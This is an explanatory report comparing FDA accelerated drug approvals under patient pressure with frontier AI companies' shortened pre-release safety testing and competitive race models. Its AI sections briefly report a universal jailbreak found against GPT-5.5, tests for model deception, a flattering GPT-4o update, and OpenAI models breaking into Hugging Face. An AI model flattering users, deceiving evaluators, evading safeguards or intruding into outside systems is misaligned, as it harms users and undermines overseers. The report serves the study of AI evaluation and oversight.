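Patients press the FDA most visibly at public hearings. Most of the 16 people who spoke at aducanumab's hearing wanted the agency to approve the drug, but patients who weren't there were more divided. People who testify are rarely a fair sample, partly because those who felt better on a drug are more likely to come than those who got worse. Their testimony is therefore weak evidence of what a drug does, though it is good evidence of what living with a disease is like.

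Members of Congress can write to the FDA about a particular drug, and many did so for eteplirsen. They can also change the agency's instructions through legislation. A 2012 law encouraged "innovative and flexible approaches" to accelerated approval and told the FDA to seek patients' views during drug development. An official who gives those views some weight is therefore partly following the law. *Experts fear FDA push to get neurological drugs to market faster* (Foley, 2023) reports that some experts worry the FDA has loosened its standards for neurological drugs under pressure from lawmakers and patients. The agency had given nine such drugs accelerated approval since 2016.

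Private meetings reach fewer people but more powerful ones. The American Geriatrics Society, which opposed approving aducanumab, wrote to the FDA on 2 June 2021, five days before the decision, that approval would be "premature". The Alzheimer's Association had arranged for its speakers to meet Cavazzoni more than four months earlier.

Companies pay for some of this advocacy. In *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (2017), McCoy and colleagues examined 104 of the largest American patient groups and found that at least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. In a broader survey the same year, Rose and colleagues found that about two thirds of the groups that responded took such money. *Drug Money*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, gives the example of the National Health Council, which praised an agreement between the FDA and the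 drug industry. The council's board included the heads of the industry's two main trade associations and executives from three drug companies.

A patient group can take a drug company's money and still be sincere. A parent whose son has Duchenne needs no payment to want a treatment, and a company will naturally give to people who already agree with it. But its money helps those people travel, organise and reach officials, while patients who doubt the drug rarely have a sponsor. Biogen included patient groups among the targets of its launch campaign for aducanumab. Some of its plans put sales and marketing for the drug at more than $3.3 billion over five years.

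### Faster reviews for organised diseases

Two famous cases can't show how often pressure matters. In a 2002 study of many drugs, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, compared the FDA's review time for each drug with the strength of patient groups for the disease it treated, adjusting for many clinical factors. Reviews were shorter when the richest group for a disease had more money and when the disease got more press coverage. Review time also varied with the number of groups, but not by the same amount for each additional group.

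Carpenter found no sign that review times changed when a different party took control of Congress or the presidency. He concluded that political influence on drug approval works mainly by drawing attention to a disease. This fits the eteplirsen case, where publicity led Woodcock to get involved without any order from a politician.

The study has two limits as evidence that patient pressure lowers the FDA's standards. First, diseases with rich patient groups and heavy press coverage differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and Carpenter could adjust only for the differences he had data on. More scientists work on these diseases, so companies may submit better evidence, and large companies may choose diseases that already have organised patients. Second, he measured the speed of approval, not the strength of the evidence the FDA required. If reviewers consider a drug for a well-known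 disease first but apply the usual standard, patients get it sooner even though the FDA hasn't accepted weaker evidence.

Staffing explains much of the overall drop in review times. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. At that rate, about 420 more staff would account for the full 14-month drop without any change in the approval standard. But staffing can't explain why the FDA reviewed drugs for some diseases faster than drugs for others in the same year, and patient groups and the press would have their effect on those differences.

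### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter's best-known study examines the FDA's standard more directly, because it looks at what happened to drugs after approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the FDA has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. From 1997 the deadline was ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one (*Prescription for Error?*, Harvard Magazine, 2008). Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline later turned out to be less safe.

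Carpenter's team counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, or left the market for safety reasons. The team first reported such problems for 14 percent of drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent of the others. After the FDA found mistakes in the data, Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings but said the agency's records were missing "a whole bunch". The corrected rates were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline from 1993 to 2005 and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

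Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance. But if just four of the 13 did not belong there, the difference would no longer be statistically significant, so a dispute over a few warnings could change the result.

Reviewers might also leave their most difficult decisions until the last weeks, in which case drugs approved just before the deadline would have more problems even if nobody hurried. One way to test this is to look separately at drugs approved after the deadline. If difficult drugs simply take longer, these should have the most problems, but if haste is to blame, they should have fewer than drugs approved just before the deadline.

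Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar link in a 2012 follow-up study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this study contained clear errors and left out obvious rival explanations. When they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but that is no reason to dismiss the reanalysis.

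The deadline studies suggest that hurried reviewers miss some dangers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of patient pressure, because the deadlines came from a bargain between the FDA, Congress and the industry, although campaigners do know when to press hardest if the date is fixed. Eteplirsen does not fit the pattern. The FDA's deadline was 26 May 2016, according to RAPS (2016), and the agency missed it by almost four months.

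### A campaign that failed

People remember eteplirsen and aducanumab because the FDA approved them over strong objections. Anyone who studied only cases like these would conclude that patient campaigns nearly always succeed.

Patient pressure did not win approval for NurOwn, a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which paralyses people and usually kills them within a few years. BrainStorm Cell Therapeutics makes NurOwn from the patient's own bone marrow cells. In the main trial, about 33 percent of treated patients met the target for slower decline, compared with 28 percent on placebo, a gap that chance could easily produce (a p-value of 0.45). ALS patients campaigned for NurOwn for years, and some said it had given them back abilities they had lost. The FDA at first declined to review the application, then did so at the company's insistence. In September 2023 its advisers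 voted 17 to 1 against the treatment, with one abstention, and BrainStorm withdrew the application the following month.

A year earlier, the FDA had approved another ALS drug, Relyvrio, after a campaign by the same patient community. Relyvrio had been tested in one small trial of 137 patients, which met its main goal. A larger trial later failed. The disease was the same for both drugs and the patients were equally determined, so the difference in evidence is the most likely reason the outcomes differed. It seems that a campaign can help a drug if officials can use its data to defend approval, but can do little otherwise.

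Decisions abroad show that the evidence left regulators room to refuse. European regulators did not approve eteplirsen, and Biogen withdrew its European application for aducanumab in April 2022. European regulators work under different laws and practices, so pressure from American patient groups can't explain all of the difference.

### Judgement that the law allows

Defenders of the two approvals say officials were doing their job, because the statute requires a surrogate to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit and officials must judge what is reasonable. Woodcock told the eteplirsen advisers that the FDA had never set out how much evidence this requires. There could be no established threshold for dystrophin, because no earlier drug had raised it. She also reminded them that rejecting a drug that works is an error, and that patients bear most of the consequences. She later told her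 staff that the approval showed flexibility "while remaining within our statutory framework" (Lincoln Daily News).

Califf upheld her decision on similar grounds. He thought a commissioner should overrule the head of the drug centre only if the available data could not support her decision. Where the science was uncertain, it was a matter of "reasoned expert opinion and judgment" (quoted in BioPharma Dive). Borio's board concluded that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence and that Unger had had a fair chance to argue against her, but it found her early involvement "troubling".

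Critics can accept that the approvals were lawful and still object to them. Bastings, an FDA official at the eteplirsen hearing, warned that accelerated approval "cannot be used to compensate for weak or insufficient data". Borio feared that approving eteplirsen would encourage other companies to apply before doing the necessary research. Unger wrote that approval would signal that "political pressure and even intimidation" guided the agency.

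Pressure is also hardest to detect when the standard is vague. If an official approves a drug when the law's clear conditions haven't been met, others can point to the broken rule. But an official breaks no rule by deciding that 3 parts in a thousand is "reasonably likely" to help, whether the reason was the biology, the boys in the hearing room or both. Woodcock herself may not have known how much each influenced her.

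Her answer to one of the advisers in April 2016 partly separates them. Asked how the families' testimony should affect the vote, she said the community's views counted "more on the benefit and the risk". On that view, the advisers would rely mainly on the trial data to judge whether a trace of dystrophin helps at all.

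## Whether competition has shortened AI safety testing

Investigators could question FDA officials and read their memos about eteplirsen and aducanumab. AI companies decide in private how long to test a model. To learn about these decisions, the public depends on employees who talk to reporters, on outside testers, and on the safety reports, called system cards, that developers publish with their models.

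These sources show clearly that outside testers often get about a week with a new model, and sometimes less. They are much weaker evidence that tests used to take longer, and weaker still that competition shortened them.

### GPT-4o and o3

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, which it had launched in May. According to the story, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and testers then squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week. This was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Three people described the episode anonymously. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "we basically failed at the process".

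A member of OpenAI's testing team, also anonymous, confirmed that testing took a week but said that was long enough. The team had done practice runs and had evaluators ready in different cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible plan because a bad result would not have delayed the launch. Even so, the team concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A named spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

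GPT-4o had one week of safety testing or about ten, depending on which tests are counted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects what system cards and testers' reports disclose about testers' access to models. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. GPT-4o's system card shows that outside experts began looking for faults in early versions at the beginning of March, about ten weeks before the launch.

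In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a broader complaint from eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, that they had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models. They contrasted this with GPT-4, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying abilities only after two, but some expected to have less than a week with the new model o3. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". The sources blamed competition, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with.

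Two of the complaints were about the quality of the tests, not their length. OpenAI had promised to check whether extra training on specialised data could make its models more useful for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but had done this only with older, weaker models. It also let testers examine unfinished versions. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final models and that no standard required the extra training.

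METR criticised the o3 tests under its own name, which makes its evidence stronger than that of the anonymous testers. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had worked "in a relatively short time" with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. But METR had more than a few days to test the model, either 15 days according to OpenAI's system card or three weeks according to METR's own report.

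GPT-4 also sets a high baseline for testing time. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release set off the present competition. That timing fits the claim that competition shortened the tests. But GPT-4 was unlike anything its testers had seen, whereas o3 followed o1, which METR had already examined, and testers can work faster on a model that resembles the previous one.

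### How long outside testers get

These are some of the periods in miclchen's list:

| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
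| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The testing periods are short, but they have not shrunk steadily. METR had more than three times as long with GPT-5 as with o1-preview a year earlier. The two periods from 2026 are short again, but they involved different testers. Many companies never disclose how long testers had, so the listed periods may not be typical.

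Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. In the table, only METR's access to GPT-5, which began four weeks before the release, comes close. Google reported that its longest outside test of Gemini 2.5 Pro took three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok-4. Both were responding to a survey for *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Neither company named its testers, so nobody can confirm the figures with them. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

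Outsiders had even less access a few years ago. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then seems to have had no special access to new models for some time, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. Companies now allow much more outside testing, and anyone who says that competition has shortened it has to explain the increase.

However, two cases from 2026 show that a short testing period can leave work unfinished. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later. It expected developing the right experiments to take "a significant amount of time", so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card and released the model on 5 February.

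The other case is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards whatever the request. In response, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test that version before the release, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the changes worked.

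By July 2026 some testers were complaining that they had only days to test a model, down from weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* adds that several testers often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap. They may therefore get much less done in a week than they would with unlimited access.

### Staying on the companies' good side

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give outside testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this explains both the short periods and the limits on use.

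The companies have a real reason to be careful about what they share with outside testers, since deeper access makes a model easier to steal or tamper with, and internal documents could help a competitor. But they also control much of what testers may publish. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's testers need the company's approval to publish what they learn before a release. Google's staff rate the severity of what outside testers find and write the reports.

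This makes the testers' public statements hard to interpret. A tester who complains publicly may lose access to the next model, so the published complaints may understate the problem. But testers also have an interest in asking for more time, since testing is their work, and anonymous testers risk little by exaggerating. METR's criticism of the o3 tests is persuasive partly because METR had something to lose by making it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from IAPS, also concludes that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

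The newest system cards include more about test results than the early ones did. In its 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, Anthropic reports that METR's testing supported its conclusion about automated AI research, but concedes that its judgment on novel chemical and biological weapons was "much less clear" than for earlier models. For Fable 5.1, released later that year, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

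OpenAI now runs some of its tests earlier. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted use inside the company. OpenAI introduced these rules after its models broke into Hugging Face. Nineteen days after publishing the card, it corrected some medical scores because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. With more time, OpenAI might have caught that mistake, although long reviews miss mistakes too.

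### What automated tests can replace

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automated tests do more work in less time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company was balancing speed and thoroughness well, according to TechBriefly.

The argument is stronger now than it was in 2025. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often the model misbehaved, which no team of people could do in a few weeks. OpenAI also trains AI models to attack its other models. In one set of tests, it drew half the attacks from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had learned more than how to resist one familiar attacker.

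Whether faster tools make up for a shorter testing period depends on how hard the faults are to find. Suppose testers need two months on average to find a dangerous ability, as they apparently did with GPT-4, and have the same chance of success each day. They have a 95 percent chance of finding it within six months, but only an 11 percent chance within a week. Tools that work five times as fast would raise the one-week chance to 44 percent. To match the old six months of testing in one week, the tools would have to work about 26 times as fast.

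Even very fast automated tools only help find faults they were designed to look for. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed OpenAI's automated tests, but human testers felt that something was off. Standard tests also become less useful over time. Amin Karbasi, a chief scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a test, companies may be training their models on it. Harder tests are expensive. The head of one testing company said that to create a realistic new hacking test, he would have to buy information about unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

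OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by experiment. It could train copies of a model with known dangerous abilities, have a human team test some for several months, run its automated tests on others for a week, and publish what each found. It could also publish the hours and computing power it spent testing each model, the day testers found each serious fault, and the faults found only after release. If the automated tests found nearly everything the human team found, the shorter schedule would be an improvement in efficiency.

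### Why a narrower lead buys less safety

These worries are older than the present competition. OpenAI expressed concern in its charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the worry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

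A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*, which is also what winning is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the second team values at *s*(1 − *e*). It is content to stay behind as long as

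*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4 (40 percent of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The threat of being overtaken is enough to make the leader cut precautions, even though the second team never overtakes and neither team has become more reckless by nature.

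Lower enmity has the opposite effect. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the leader could maintain complete safety even with the narrow lead. OpenAI's charter included a promise that could lower enmity, which was to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it if it came close to building human-level AI first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both, because a team that can see a rival close behind knows when it has to cut corners to stay ahead. AI companies publish their models' scores on the same public tests, so they are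 closer to the case in which each team knows both capabilities.

The model assumes a race that ends once, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and can recover from falling behind. It also assumes that all safety work slows a company down, although finding a fault before release can save the company an expensive recall. The formula is best read as a reason to expect less testing when the leaders are close together, not as an estimate of how much less.

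### Race models from 2026

In the model in Gan's November paper, competing companies go faster than they would under a shared rule for three reasons. First, companies prefer earlier profits. Second, a catastrophe caused by one company would ruin all of them, but each considers only the added risk to itself when it speeds up. Third, a company that arrives early is more likely to win the market.

Gan measures each reason against delay by how much of the danger an extra month of work must remove before a company accepts it. When a common rule delays every company, the threshold is 0.25 percent, which reflects only the preference for earlier profits because the companies' relative positions don't change. For a company deciding alone in a three-way race, the threshold is 8.3 percent, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. Such a company would refuse a month of work that removed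 5 percent of the danger, although all three would be better off if they all accepted it.

The scenario covers the period in which AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field:

| Situation | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Companies count all the danger they add, but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
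| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest alone eliminates most of the extra risk, but so does making companies count all the danger they add. The share that Gan attributes to the contest therefore depends on which change comes first. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the racing companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities, so the calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race but doesn't measure its actual strength.

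In the main scenario, every company devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety. If a rule raised this to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The drop would be larger if the companies did not respond to feeling safer by racing harder.

Gan also summarises two other papers from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can see danger rising as they advance, and find that a slowdown is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities. Two firms that want to slow down together each have to know whether the other is cheating. But ignorance was safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team makes one choice and has no agreement to keep.

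### An experiment with paired players

Mathematical models assume that competitors calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs to play a race for money. Each player acted as a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

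The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time and won had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but people did not. People who liked gambling, according to a separate test, did not choose Unsafe more often either.

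The rules help explain the first result. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and 110.4 points in total, with a 6.7 percent chance of a setback in the 60 percent group and 10 percent in the 90 percent group. The average is therefore 103 points in the 60 percent group and 99 in the 90 percent group, so one risky move earns almost the same in both, as long as the opponent does not copy it.

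A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when an opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

The paper takes its title from the finding about falling behind, but that finding is the weaker of the two. It is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they say that the results do not establish cause and effect.

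The game is also limited as evidence about AI companies. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more cautiously people would play without one. The players risked only their own winnings and faced no regulators, customers or colleagues, whereas an AI developer's decision can hurt people outside the race. They could also see every move their opponent made, while companies can see when a rival releases a model but rarely how well it was tested.

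Still, some companies have clauses that let them lower their safeguards when a rival does, which resembles the copying in the experiment. The experiment makes it more believable that people with no special taste for risk would act on such a clause.

### Documents, unnamed sources and models

The best evidence is about how long outside testers had access. Several developers' own system cards record that testers had about a week or less, and in two of the cases from 2026 important work was left unfinished. This would be concerning even if the companies had no rivals.

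The claim that OpenAI cut its testing from months to days comes mostly from unnamed people. Their accounts are credible, because eight people told the Financial Times much the same thing and an OpenAI representative agreed that the GPT-4o tests were squeezed. But the accounts mix different testers and kinds of test, and the only long testing period they offer for comparison is GPT-4's.

It is even less certain that competition caused the shortening. The people who blamed it were close to the decisions, and the theory gives a good reason to believe them. However, testing could also have shortened because tools improved, because new AI models resembled their predecessors, or because executives would have wanted an early launch even without competitors. The theoretical models show that a race can reduce safety, but they contain no data about how companies test.

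Companies already have records that could show whether shorter safety tests are due to competition or better tools: the dates they started and finished each set of tests, the launch dates they first planned, and the releases they delayed. Competition would be the most likely cause if tests became shorter mainly when a rival was about to launch, but better tools would be a more plausible explanation if tests became shorter at the same rate whatever rivals were doing.

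## Whether the missing evidence arrives after release

Nearly everyone who wants a product released early promises to correct mistakes later. The FDA approved ddI based on a blood test because trials of its real effects were almost finished, and AI developers say they will watch how a model behaves in use and fix what goes wrong. Mistakes get corrected only if somebody finishes the study, the result arrives in time to matter, and an official or company acts on it. More than 30 years of drug approvals show how often that happens.

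### What became of the cancer drugs

The FDA has used accelerated approval more for cancer than for any other disease. Researchers count these approvals by indication (one drug for one use) because the FDA judges each use separately.

Gyawali, Hey and Kesselheim published the best-known count in 2019, in *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for only 19 of 93 indications approved up to May 2017. For another 19, the trial had found an improvement in the same surrogate the FDA had relied on for approval, but measuring that surrogate again can't show whether it is related to patients' health. For 20 more, the improvement was in a different surrogate.

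Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed newer drugs in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, published in 2024. They looked at 46 indications that had been on the market for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer life or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43 percent. Two other studies, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* and *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, cover longer periods, and the outcomes are much alike:

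| Study | Years of approval | Indications | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* | 2012–2020 | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* | 1992–2022 | 167 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

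The FDA often granted full approval without proof that patients lived longer. In the 90-indication study, it considered the benefit verified for 51 indications, but only 27 had evidence of longer survival. It must therefore have accepted other evidence for at least 24. Liu and colleagues found that the FDA most often relied on progression-free survival, the time before a tumour grows or the patient dies. In one case it granted full approval even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

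In the 167-indication study, the median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, trials that showed a large benefit finished in a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. Because favorable results tend to arrive sooner, the drugs still waiting at any given time are probably worse than average. Among the 133 indications with a final outcome, 23 percent ended in withdrawal. If the 34 still waiting are withdrawn at twice that rate, the overall share will be 28 percent.

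A survival benefit is hard to show because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which can hide a real benefit. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* covers all 392 American cancer approvals from 2006 to 2023, accelerated or not, and finds a survival benefit for 32 percent. In the study of 90 accelerated approvals, the share was 30 percent. The lack of a demonstrated survival benefit may therefore be less particular to accelerated approval than its critics suppose.

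Fewer studies cover drugs for diseases other than cancer, but in 2022 the health department's inspector general reviewed all accelerated approvals. Of 278 drug applications, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. About a third of those had missed their original completion date, four of them by more than five years.

### Taking a drug away

A drug can stay on the market for years after a failed trial. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a trial with about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The agency withdrew the drug in April 2023.

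The FDA approved midodrine in 1996 for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand. No company had confirmed a benefit by 2010, when the agency proposed to withdraw the drug. About 100,000 Americans were taking it. Patients and doctors protested, and within weeks the FDA said midodrine would stay on the market while companies ran more trials.

The patients had a reasonable argument for keeping the drug. If someone can stand up without fainting for the first time in years, that is some evidence the drug works, though it is no substitute for a trial. An official who refuses to approve a drug denies patients a hope, but one who withdraws it after approval takes away a treatment they believe is working, even though the evidence for it is no worse than what the FDA once accepted.

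An approval is easier to withdraw when companies and doctors lose little by it. In 2021 the FDA's cancer office reviewed ten approved uses of immunotherapy drugs that had failed their confirmatory trials, and companies withdrew four before the public meeting. The drugs stayed on sale for other cancers, so the companies kept most of their income and doctors could still prescribe them.

Congress strengthened the FDA's hand in December 2022, after the aducanumab approval. Under the new law:

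- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug.
- It must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date.
- The company must report its progress every six months, and failing to run the trial diligently is an offence.
- To withdraw a drug, the FDA must give its reasons, offer the company a meeting and a written appeal, and take public comments. It no longer has to hold the kind of formal hearing that delayed the Makena decision.

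In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said "under way" generally means that the company has begun enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date. The withdrawal procedure is also faster. The agency first used it to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, after patients taking it seemed to die sooner in the confirmatory trial. The process took seven months from the formal proposal to the final decision in February 2024, compared with 30 months for Makena. But the maker had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States, so few patients had reason to object.

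Under the law, the FDA "may" withdraw a drug after a failed trial but doesn't have to, so the drug can stay on the market if the official in charge prefers to keep it.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy from Sarepta, the maker of eteplirsen. A single infusion delivers a virus carrying a gene for microdystrophin, a shortened form of the muscle protein dystrophin. In an early trial with 41 boys, treated patients made microdystrophin but did not move significantly better than those on placebo. Only the four- and five-year-olds seemed to benefit.

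On 22 June 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval for boys of those ages who could still walk, using microdystrophin as the surrogate endpoint. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's centre for biological products, made the decision against his reviewers' advice. Sarepta set the price at $3.2 million.

The confirmatory trial was on time: Sarepta had enrolled all 125 boys before the approval and announced the results four months after it. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys gained 2.6 points in a year and boys on placebo gained 1.9. Chance could easily produce that gap (a p-value of 0.24), so the trial missed its primary endpoint, the result it was designed to test. Treated boys did slightly better on secondary measures, such as getting up from the floor about 0.6 seconds faster.

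FDA reviewers thought the secondary results could not make up for the confirmatory trial's failure to meet its main goal. Marks found those results convincing and overruled the reviewers again. In June 2024 the FDA widened the use of Elevidys, granting full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a 16-year-old had died of acute liver failure after treatment. A 15-year-old died of the same cause in June. Neither could walk, so both belonged to the group the FDA had added in 2024 on the weaker evidence. Sarepta stopped supplying the drug for patients who could not walk.

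Then a 51-year-old man died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same virus. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first but agreed three days later. Families called for the drug's return. The FDA investigated the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil and concluded that Elevidys had not caused it. On 28 July it let Sarepta resume shipments for boys who could walk. Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks, left the agency the next day and was back within two weeks.

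In November 2025 the FDA removed patients who can't walk from the label for Elevidys, added its strongest type of warning, for liver failure, and ordered Sarepta to follow about 200 patients. *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reports that sales of the drug were falling by July 2026.

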